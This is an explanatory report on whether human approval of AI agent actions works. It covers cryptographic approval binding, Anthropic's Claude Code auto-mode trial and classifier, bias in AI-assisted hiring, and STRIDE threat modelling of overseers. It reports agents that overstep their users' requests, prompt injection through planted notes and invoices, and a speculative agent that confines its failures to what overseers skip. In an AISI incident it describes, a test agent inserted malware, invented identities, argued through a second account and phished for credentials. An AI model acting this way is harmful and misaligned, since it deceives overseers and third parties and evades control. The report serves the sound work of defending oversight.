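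By the team's reading, none of the runtimes produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. They typically store the answer as an unsigned yes or no. The approval code also usually runs in the same process as the agent, so it lacks agent independence under the team's assumptions. A careful developer could add much of what these defaults lack, but a company that buys an agent with "human approval" can't infer from the label that the approval is bound to any particular action.

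Several groups are working on a common format for the missing record. The IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), another individual draft, describes a signed approval that covers one exact action and that outsiders could check without relying on the agent's operator. The FIDO Alliance is the industry body behind passkeys. Its chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, warns that without shared standards companies will build incompatible payment systems for agents.

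### Google's and Microsoft's designs

Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for agents that shop. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. If our supplier used the protocol, it would sign a statement of the purchase, called the checkout. The agent would then prepare two mandates, one authorising the purchase and the other the payment, each containing a digest of the checkout. The owner would review and sign both on a "trusted surface", which must not use a language model. The supplier would check that the signed purchase matched its own checkout, and the company that provides the payment credentials would check the payment mandate.

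All this applies when the owner is present. In AP2's autonomous mode, the owner signs a set of limits in advance, and the agent later signs the specific purchase with its own key. The mandates then prove that the payment fits the owner's limits, but not that the owner approved this payment. Our owner's rule would therefore require the mode in which the owner is present.

When Kodathala and colleagues tested AP2's reference code, it rejected every attempt to change what a mandate covered. But its sample display identifies the payee by a name the merchant chooses, while the mandate depends on a separate identifier, so two different payees can look the same. A spending budget also limits the total only if the company that installs AP2 tracks earlier payments. Neither problem breaks the signed mandates, but either could undermine the owner's control in a real installation.

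Microsoft's design covers agent actions in general. Microsoft's (2026) announcement of its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit listed approval workflows with "quorum logic", which require a set number of approvers to agree. A later design document for the toolkit specifies how to bind an approval to one exact action. The system computes a digest of the whole action, uses each approval only once and blocks the action if a check fails. It also doesn't accept a language model's output as a human approval. Kodathala and colleagues considered this the strongest outside design they tested.

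Unlike AP2, Microsoft's design does not have the approver sign the action, so an outsider has to trust the company's records. It also leaves the display and the flood limits to the software that hosts the toolkit, and in the test it accepted 50 pending requests. These choices suit a company that controls its own servers and wants to protect a database, but they are less suitable when a bank, a merchant and a customer may later disagree about who approved what. AP2 mandates are meant for such disputes. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which describes how to use them in a related shopping protocol, requires a fixed data format because someone may need to verify a mandate months later.

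### When an exact match is still the wrong action

Effect binding guarantees that the action matches the approval, even if both are wrong. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes AP2 and concludes that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a transaction reflects the user's intent, because someone can manipulate the information the agent used to prepare it. If a thief sends our company a forged invoice with the thief's account number, the owner's phone will display that number accurately, and the bank will pay the thief exactly as the owner approved.

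*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) addresses part of this by checking where the contents of an action came from. Its design requires every protected detail, and the event that triggered the action, to have authority for that same action. In our payment example, an invoice might be allowed to supply the amount, but any new bank account would have to come from the company's supplier records. This would stop the forged invoice unless the thief had also changed the records.

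Circumstances can also change after the owner approves. *From Intent to Execution Grant* mentions evidence that expires and policies that a company replaces in the meantime. If the supplier cancels the order an hour after the owner signs, the digest will still match. A short expiry time reduces this risk, and the gateway could check the order again before paying.

Proving that an action was approved also doesn't prove that it was carried out as approved. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) distinguish evidence of who an agent is, evidence that a request was authorised and evidence of what the system then did. They consider the separation between the last two a central open problem. ASU addresses this problem by executing only the stored descriptor, which works as long as the gateway and the bank are trustworthy.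 The owner's signature can't show what either of them did afterwards, so the company still has to compare its receipts with the bank statement.

Finally, even when each action matches its approval, the sequence can break the owner's instructions. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into the report. The request to send that report names the right file and recipient, so effect binding does not block it.

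The proposed remedy is a monitor that tracks which data went into each file and compares the result with the user's original restriction. In 240 malicious runs with two small open models, blocking whatever the monitor flagged or could not assess reduced harmful executions from 110 to 13. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 214 to 206 out of 240. Showing people the combined consequence may also help. In a trial with 80 participants, reviewers approved 24.2% of unsafe requests when they saw that consequence and 43.3% when they saw only the exact details of the action. But the monitor needs a complete record of what the agent did. When parts of the record were missing, it detected 64% of these multi-step violations, down from 86%.

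## Do people who must approve an AI's actions catch the dangerous ones?

The proofs about approval systems reduce the owner's decision to a yes or a no, and the tests of ASU used simulated approvers whose attentiveness the researchers had to assume. Anthropic has tested real people using Claude Code, its coding agent. In the manual setting, users must approve most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network.

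### Anthropic's trial

In the trial described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and had them work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

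Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, a second AI model, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed flat.

The decline fits what developers call approval fatigue, in which people who answer many prompts stop paying close attention. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. These figures suggest that if a company only cut the number of prompts, people would still approve most dangerous commands.

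### How the automated check works

Anthropic calls the setting with the automated check "auto mode". In August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Current documentation from Anthropic gives it as the default for interactive sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use the settings for US health data. An action goes through up to four steps:

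1. Claude Code applies the user's own "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules. It suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because they would let dangerous commands skip the check.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without further review.
3. A second model, the classifier, judges nearly everything else, including most commands and web requests. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If that first answer is to block, it reasons through the case and decides again.
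4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can try a safer way to do the job.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the web pages the agent reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this stops the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision and keeps planted text from reaching the classifier. The classifier performed worse when the developers included the agent's messages and tool results. Similarly, Kodathala and colleagues found that models performed worse when they judged an agent's description of a request instead of the request itself.

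The classifier's hardest task is deciding whether the user authorised an action. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a software project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine. The classifier should block this because the request was vague and the deletion could not be undone.

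In tests of an earlier version, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The quick first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of these but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, so adding the second stage made the check much less disruptive but somewhat less safe. In most of the misses the developers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

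If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions, and auto mode resumes once the user approves one. Users can also look through recently blocked actions and approve them. If the agent is running unattended, nobody can approve a blocked action, so the agent skips it and carries on with other work.

Users can also state limits in the conversation. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier treats this as a reason to block deployments. But the classifier finds these limits by rereading the conversation at every check, so a limit can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic advises users to write a deny rule, which Claude Code applies in every mode.

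### Combining the check with a person

Because testers and the check judged the same commands, the trial can also help predict what would happen if a company used both. Anthropic published the two totals and reported that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the check allowed. The other figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
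|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of them, about 5%. If human and machine errors had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands the check missed apparently tended to be harder for people to recognise too, so the testers were a weaker backup than their low overall catch rate suggests.

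If a company had let either the person or the check stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the check alone. Someone would have to answer every prompt to gain that 0.6 percentage points.

Letting a person overrule the check could be much worse. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands the check blocked. If people with the final say had answered the same way, the combined system would have stopped only 137 commands, about 13%. People would probably look harder at a command if they knew the check had flagged it, and they would have fewer prompts to answer. But the trial did not test this, so a company that gives staff an override should measure how they use it.

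A more promising design leaves the many routine commands to the check and uses a fixed rule to send a few consequential actions to a person, whatever the check's result. In our example, the check could cover the agent's file sorting and invoice reading, while the bank still holds the 5,000-dollar payment for the owner's signature. The owner may know that the company never ordered the goods, which the check could not determine from the payment request. Claude Code supports a weaker version of this in the harness, where a user's "ask" rule produces a prompt even in auto mode.

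Anthropic gives similar advice. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it describes auto mode as no substitute for careful human review there. The trial does not contradict this, because it measured what people did when approving prompts was a small part of another job. Owners who open one payment request a week and compare it with an order book are doing something quite different. (Whether people keep their authority over actions that only a check reviews is a separate question.)

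### What users do with permission prompts

In real use, developers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Like the 95% agreement rate in the VioGén audit, this is weak evidence of carelessness on its own, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which is stronger evidence that they pay attention. They may reject a plan simply because they want different software, but they could hardly do so that often without reading at least some of it.

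Many users have also reduced or removed the approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% whose rules, such as permission to run any Python program, have nearly the same effect. It also found that 62% had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. In those sessions, an approval step in the harness provides no protection, however attentive the user is.

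*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information. For example, a prompt might name a script without showing what it would do, so a user who approved `python3 setup.py` would authorise whatever code that file contained.

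Repeated approvals may have little to do with trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes them partly to habit, fatigue and pressure to deliver. One interviewee refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and did not know whether it still respected the boundary. People have less reason to study the next prompt if refusing seems to achieve so little.

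Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval to real sessions in auto mode, all from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and they came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

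This result agrees with the trial but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own settings rather than being assigned them at random. The two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they did. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if auto mode changed how often Anthropic's systems flagged a session, the comparison could overstate or understate auto mode's benefit.

### How far the trial generalises

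The testers were working on unfamiliar code in an environment built for the study, and they had nothing of their own to lose. A developer who sees a command to delete a database in their own project might recognise the name, remember that the database has no backup and refuse. The testers had no such knowledge to draw on, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter. They knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, though perhaps about their code's quality rather than the prompts.

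The trial also covered only coding, so it can't show how well people would review other actions, such as payments. A software command can be hard to interpret even for a professional, whereas a payment is mainly a name, an account and an amount. The owner of a small company might do much better than 13.6% on payments, or might do just as badly after approving forty genuine invoices.

Anthropic reported how often people and the check stopped dangerous commands in the trial, but not how often either would have stopped harmless ones, so a reviewer who refused everything would score 100% on the published measure. Anthropic's separate figures suggest the check rarely blocks harmless commands, but they come from an earlier version and a different set of actions. Anthropic sells Claude Code and reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code contributions, so it has a commercial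 interest in fewer approval prompts.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But he also points out that auto mode's check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of the check could stop an agent from following a software package's plausible instructions to run a second package that steals data.

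Outside testers have tried to defeat the check. The safety company Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples, and the check's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 prompt injection attacks on recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only about 0.1% succeeded against the same models with permission checks off, so nearly all the resistance in that test came from the models rather than the check.

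### Do people do better when they have more to go on?

Two smaller studies found much higher refusal rates. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* also tested an ordinary approval prompt with only a short description of the action. Participants refused 45% of unsafe requests with that prompt, over three times the rate in Anthropic's trial. They refused about 76% with the screen that stated the combined consequence of the agent's steps.

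Half of the requests in that study were unsafe, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, which is closer to normal work. The study's participants were also unpaid volunteers, in groups of only 20, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. A full log of the agent's steps had already cut unsafe approvals to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from adding information. After statistical adjustment, the further benefit of organising the log around consequences could have been zero.

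The better screens took participants longer. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the combined consequence. For someone who answers a hundred prompts a day, that adds up to 27 minutes and 55 minutes respectively. Participants also rated the work as more demanding and refused more legitimate requests, 14% compared with 8%. The extra time and effort and the additional refusals seem reasonable for a few large payments, but few people would accept them for every command that a coding agent runs.

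Users can also save attention by writing rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved each action individually, and some relied on an automated review. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences, such as spending money or deleting something.

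The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 but gave the weakest protection. About 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in that group, compared with about 40% when people had to approve each action and 46% with the automated review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions. They later approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, and the rules themselves allowed only a few.

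That result matters to the owner of our company because "ask me about payments" is also an "ask" rule, which only gives the owner a chance to refuse. A rule that forbids payments the owner would never want, such as transfers to a personal account, offers protection even on a day when the owner is approving everything.

In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action blocked about 6 percentage points more of the unrequested actions than the automated review did. The study was too small for that gap to mean much, but it showed no sign of the large advantage that the automated check had over people in Anthropic's trial. Unrequested actions are also not necessarily dangerous, and some participants may have been happy to let the agent do a little extra.

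### When the AI recommends a person

A recruiter checking an AI's ranking of candidates for bias has a harder task than someone checking for a destructive command. Each biased recommendation can look reasonable on its own, and the bias may become visible only across hundreds of them.

Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. A permission prompt invites people to follow the agent's recommendation, since by asking to take an action the agent has in effect recommended it. An automated check could encourage them to overlook problems if they assume that anything it let through is safe. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to disregard advice that would have helped them.

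The Joint Research Centre's *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. The researchers first had 528 people do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money, then used the results to train AI systems to predict how well an applicant would do. The "fair" systems did not use gender or nationality, while the "generic" systems used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

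The researchers then recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and asked each to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. One group decided alone, another got recommendations from a fair system, and a third got them from a generic system. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had actually performed.

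Despite the warning, participants followed the fair and generic systems equally often. Without a system's recommendations, they had favoured women over men. That preference disappeared when they used the fair system and became a preference for men when they used the generic one. The overseers therefore let the system's bias affect the outcome, although they were free to reject its recommendations.

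They did this without following the advice closely. Even when the system graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But even this weak reliance changed who was hired, so an employer can't take frequent disagreement with the AI as proof that its recruiters are correcting it. Their oversight is useful only if they reject bad recommendations more often than good ones, which these participants didn't do.

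*BiasLab* (2026) cites another experiment, in which people followed a biased system much more closely. They chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they worked alone, but when a racially biased AI gave them recommendations, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. The two experiments differed in their participants, their task and how they presented the advice, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the setting. Human choice did not reliably remove the bias in either experiment.

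The Joint Research Centre's interviews help explain why. The 13 professionals interviewed saw their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Centre's summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. It recommends monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. For our company's hiring tool, this would mean comparing the recruiter's rejections over a year, because reviewing applications one at a time would probably miss a pattern of discrimination.

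### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem will grow with use, because "oversight degrades the overseer". In its account, users must judge whether each of the agent's steps is safe while also trying to get a job done. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent.

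Mitchell and colleagues next argue that the user loses skill as well as attention. People who delegate a task practise it less, and eventually they may not know enough to spot an error. This idea comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails. A bookkeeper who has not reconciled an account for two years may not notice an odd invoice.

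They also describe a possible feedback loop through training. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could reward agents for confident summaries that discourage scrutiny, even if no developer intends this. An agent that could predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect might even confine its failures to those parts of its work.

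Anthropic's trial supports the claim that attention falls within a session, but it did not follow anyone long enough to measure a loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for that loss is weaker. It comes from research into other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their own experience, and early studies of tasks such as writing essays with AI. The feedback loop is a plausible hypothesis, and they present it as a possibility.

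They propose six groups of remedies. The table applies each to our company.

| Remedy | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction, which makes people think before they approve | Have the owner write down the expected amount before seeing the agent's figure |
| Decision design, which saves attention for questions that need judgment | Let software check sums and account numbers, and show related invoices together |
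| Behavioural monitoring, which measures how well people are reviewing | Plant a few false invoices, and watch for reviews that get quicker while approvals stay constant |
| Training and exercises | Have the bookkeeper process some invoices without AI every month |
| Workload and scheduling | Limit the length of review sessions and rotate the work |
| Role design | Choose an approver who knows the suppliers and gains nothing when a payment goes out |

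Planted errors are the most useful of these for finding out whether a company has a problem. The dangerous command in Anthropic's trial was a planted error, and airports test their screeners the same way. A company that planted one false invoice a month would learn more about its approver than from any number of signed approvals. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff. If reviewers are given a target for review time, they can also meet it by leaving the window open.

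Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which gives some support for reviewing related actions together. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. The owner could approve a sensible plan to pay this month's suppliers and never see that one of the accounts had changed. It is safer if approving a plan reduces the number of prompts for small actions, while each large payment still needs separate approval.

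Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions, often in the middle of a long sequence. Only longer studies can settle whether people will adapt. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these tools are necessary but point out that a tired or inexpert reader may not use them, and that explanations can create unearned trust. This reply is more convincing than the first because several of the other remedies, such as breaks and planted errors, work even when the overseer's judgment has already declined.

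### A change that a human refused

People sometimes stop a dangerous action that every other safeguard has missed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes such a case in its *Incident Report* (2026). In a July 2026 test, AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge to solve. It had deliberately given them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

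In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused the code. AISI discovered the activity only on 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network.

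According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), a student, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer that the proposed change contained malware. The agent edited its code to look harmless and argued with Demir, and a second account it controlled joined in. Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it contained malware.

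Demir worked under far better conditions than Anthropic's testers. He was examining one suspicious change rather than a long series of prompts, he had time to run an experiment, and he had no deadline that he could meet only by approving the change. He also had a tool that could test the agent's claim independently of the agent. A company can give its approvers most of these advantages, but only for a small number of decisions.

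AISI reports that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that would reliably stop a more capable agent. It therefore does not treat the outcome as proof that human review is enough. It is now restricting internet access during such tests and adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. It cautions that the incident involved a few events under unusual conditions, so it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

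The refusal depended on a technical barrier, because the agent could propose a change to the project but not accept it. SC Media reports that the agent also sent the maintainer and another developer emails, some with malicious downloads, to try to steal the credentials it needed to accept the change itself.

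## How can the overseers and their tools be protected?

Security researchers argue that organisations that rely on oversight should expect attacks like the one on the maintainer in AISI's incident. If a system's safety depends on a person's decision, anyone who wants to cause harm has a reason to attack that person, the screen they read or the connection that carries their answer. An approver therefore adds to the system's attack surface, the set of points where an intruder can try to get in or interfere.

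For the 5,000-dollar payment, these points include the owner's phone, the bank's procedure for replacing a lost phone, and anyone who can approve payments while the owner is away. An attacker could compromise any of them without touching the agent. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) therefore argues that organisations should evaluate human-in-the-loop designs as security controls instead of assuming they are sufficient.

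### Putting people in the diagram

Threat modelling is a systematic search for weaknesses in a design, ideally before anyone builds it. The analyst draws a diagram of the system, lists what needs protection and works out how an attacker could damage it. The researchers apply this to oversight by treating the whole arrangement as an IT application and including the people in the diagram.

The data-flow diagram has six parts, with arrows showing what passes between them: the users, the AI system, the overseers, the software they work with, their superiors and an external advisory board. Suppose our company has grown and the owner has handed approvals to a clerk. Employees send invoices to the agent, which sends proposed payments to the clerk, who can refuse them or stop the agent. An approval app shows the clerk the details of each payment. The owner gives the clerk instructions and receives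 reports. The company's auditors act as the advisory board and issue rules on what the clerk must check.

The analyst then marks the boundaries between parts with different privileges. The general model has five such boundaries. For example, an employee may request a payment but not release it. Each message that crosses a boundary needs a check on who sent it and whether the sender is allowed to make the request.

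A conventional software diagram might stop at the clerk's screen. If the diagram also includes the owner, an instruction such as "approve everything by five o'clock" becomes a flow of data that somebody could forge. Besides the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, the things to protect now include Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight: power over the outcome, knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Bribing the clerk therefore counts as a security threat, even if every computer remains intact.

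### Six kinds of loss

To find the threats, the analyst goes through the diagram with STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft whose name is an acronym of six categories. Each would cost our company something different:

- **Spoofing** (using someone else's identity): the agent obeys a person who is not the clerk, or the clerk obeys a person who is not the owner.
- **Tampering** (altering data or software): the clerk makes a careful decision from a false picture.
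- **Repudiation** (acting without leaving reliable evidence): nobody can establish who ordered an intervention, so a dishonest clerk can deny it and an honest one can't prove their innocence.
- **Information disclosure:** outsiders obtain the clerk's credentials or the company's data.
- **Denial of service:** the clerk can't reach the agent, which carries on without supervision.
- **Elevation of privilege:** an employee, or the agent itself, gains powers that belong to the overseers, such as setting the approval threshold.

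The model also treats AI agents that deceive their overseers as attackers. AISI's test agent was spoofing when it invented identities to pressure the maintainer.

### An eye clinic

A medical example shows how the analysis leads to countermeasures. A clinic scans patients' retinas, and an AI system suggests diagnoses and treatments. The overseers are the doctors who review these suggestions. They answer to a chief physician on medical matters and a business director on administrative ones, and outside bodies issue guidelines. An attacker has up to five ways in: the patient's place at the scanner, the scanner's controls, the doctors' logins, instructions from superiors and the clinic's network.

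The doctors can log in remotely, so an attacker could trick one of them into giving away a password by sending an email that appears to come from the IT department (spoofing). If the clinic required a second login factor, the password alone would not be enough to log in. Intrusion detection, which monitors a network for signs of attack, might also reveal the intruder.

Passwords and encryption would not stop a patient from misleading the AI with specially made contact lenses (tampering), because the scanner would accurately record a misleading image. The clinic would need to test the model against such tricks, and the doctor would need evidence from a source other than the scanner. The diagram sensibly includes the conversation between doctor and patient as a separate data flow, since the patient's symptoms may contradict the AI's suggestion.

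The consulting room is a weak point because doctors often read the results on a computer there, and a short-staffed clinic may leave patients alone with it. A visitor could look at other people's records (information disclosure) or attach a device that issues commands, which might appear in the log as the doctor's (repudiation). Malicious software introduced through the scanner could let the AI system read stored records it is not authorized to access (elevation of privilege).

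The clinic can set its machines to accept only registered devices, which is a technical control. It can also instruct staff never to leave patients alone with the equipment, but this is a policy requirement and is most likely to fail when the clinic is short of staff. Blocking all external devices would be safer than either measure but could make the equipment unusable.

If a denial-of-service attack shuts down the clinic's network, the scanner can still work on its own, so emergency examinations could continue. But the doctors would lose the software they use to check the AI. The clinic should decide in advance what doctors do in that case, for example ignore the AI's suggestions until the software is back.

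Oversight at the clinic can also fail without an attacker. The doctors both use the AI and oversee it, so a doctor who has followed a bad suggestion may not report it, because doing so would expose the doctor's own mistake. The remedy is to spread oversight over several layers, for instance by having a colleague review a sample of cases.

### Which measure protects what

The table sorts the main countermeasures by type and by the conditions for effective oversight that they protect.

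| Countermeasure | Type | Conditions it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login for overseers and superiors | Technical | Power, because outsiders can't easily give orders in their names |
| Encrypted connections | Technical | Power and knowledge, because nobody can alter commands or alerts on the way |
| Logs that overseers and agents can't edit | Technical, but someone must read them | Knowledge, and to some extent intentions, because misconduct is harder to deny |
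| Intrusion detection | Technical, but someone must respond | Power and knowledge |
| Backup connection and manual procedure | Both | Power during an outage |
| Reserve staff | Organisational | Power, and self-control under a heavy workload |
| Training against manipulation | Organisational | Knowledge and self-control |
| Confidential channel for reporting threats | Organisational | Self-control |
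| Rules on disclosing conflicts of interest | Organisational | Intentions |
| Red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker | Both | Whichever conditions the exercise covers |

The technical measures mostly protect power and knowledge. Signed approvals from an enrolled phone would make the logs much stronger but would not show whether someone had threatened or paid the clerk to sign.

### Too few people to answer

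Overseers can become unavailable without an attack. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly one-third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation check before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some responses came late enough to add to the congestion, and the company temporarily paused its service in the area.

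Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. It responded to the backlog by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. This reduces the demand for oversight, which is reasonable if the cars make good decisions. If they don't, a company needs reserve staff for its worst day. An attacker could create the same backlog by flooding the approver with requests.

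What happens to unanswered requests matters as much as the number of staff. Our company can let a payment wait overnight with little harm, but a car that waits at a junction blocks the street. Eliminating a process also removes the need for someone to approve it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that organisations consider reducing or eliminating low-value repetitive processes, which may be less risky than giving them to an agent.

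### Bribes and threats

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase revealed that criminals had bribed overseas customer support agents to hand over confidential records. Weiss and Roberts (2025) report that the criminals obtained personal data on tens of thousands of customers, and that the breach could cost the company as much as $400 million. A person who approves an AI's actions is in a similar position to these agents, with legitimate access that is worth money to someone else. Stronger logins offer little protection against bribery because the bribed person is authorized to log in.

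Organisations can require staff to disclose conflicts of interest and teach them to recognise attempts to influence them. To counter coercion, they can set up a secure reporting channel and rehearse how to escalate reports of threats. Software can support these measures by requiring two approvers for large payments, ideally from different departments, so that a criminal has to corrupt or frighten both. A one-day delay on payments to new accounts would also give a threatened clerk time to report the threat. Both payment controls would slow honest payments, so our company might reserve them for sums it could not afford to lose.

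### How much does training help?

Phishing uses fraudulent messages to trick people into clicking a link or revealing a password. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a randomised trial of anti-phishing training with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. Over eight months the employer sent ten simulated phishing emails. Employees who clicked saw either training material or, in the control group, an ordinary error page.

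Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%, partly because people saw the material only after clicking, so each simulation trained only a small minority. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds. People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later lure, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than other employees.

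*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports much better results from a year-long programme at 20 companies with over 1,300 employees. The rate of unsafe actions fell from 8.5% to 4.2% within six months, and employees who failed a test and completed the follow-up training were 70% less likely to repeat the mistake. But the fall in unsafe actions is a before-and-after comparison, and the later emails may only have been easier to spot. Ho and colleagues warn that some lures catch 1 or 2% of people and others more than 30%. The randomised trial is the stronger evidence, although it tested training as one employer delivered it and a better course might do more.

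According to HR Dive, the hospital researchers recommend that organisations concentrate on technical measures, such as two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website. Such a password manager would not enter the clerk's password on a fake approval page, however convincing. But it would not stop the clerk from obeying a caller who imitated the owner's voice. To prevent that, the company needs a rule that the clerk calls back on a known number, and the clerk has to follow it.

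### How good is the analysis?

STRIDE depends heavily on the people who use it. In an industrial case study, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a team used STRIDE to document 27 threats. None was wrong, but the researchers judged that 15 lacked enough information because the team had not identified an attack scenario or a vulnerability. A note that "someone could deceive the clerk" would have the same defect. To act on it, the company would need to know who could deceive the clerk, through which channel and with what result.

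In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), 45 students analysed a home monitoring system. They found fewer threats of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of the other four STRIDE threat types. The system may have had fewer of them, but an oversight team should look hard for both, since they concern who gave an order and who was entitled to give it.

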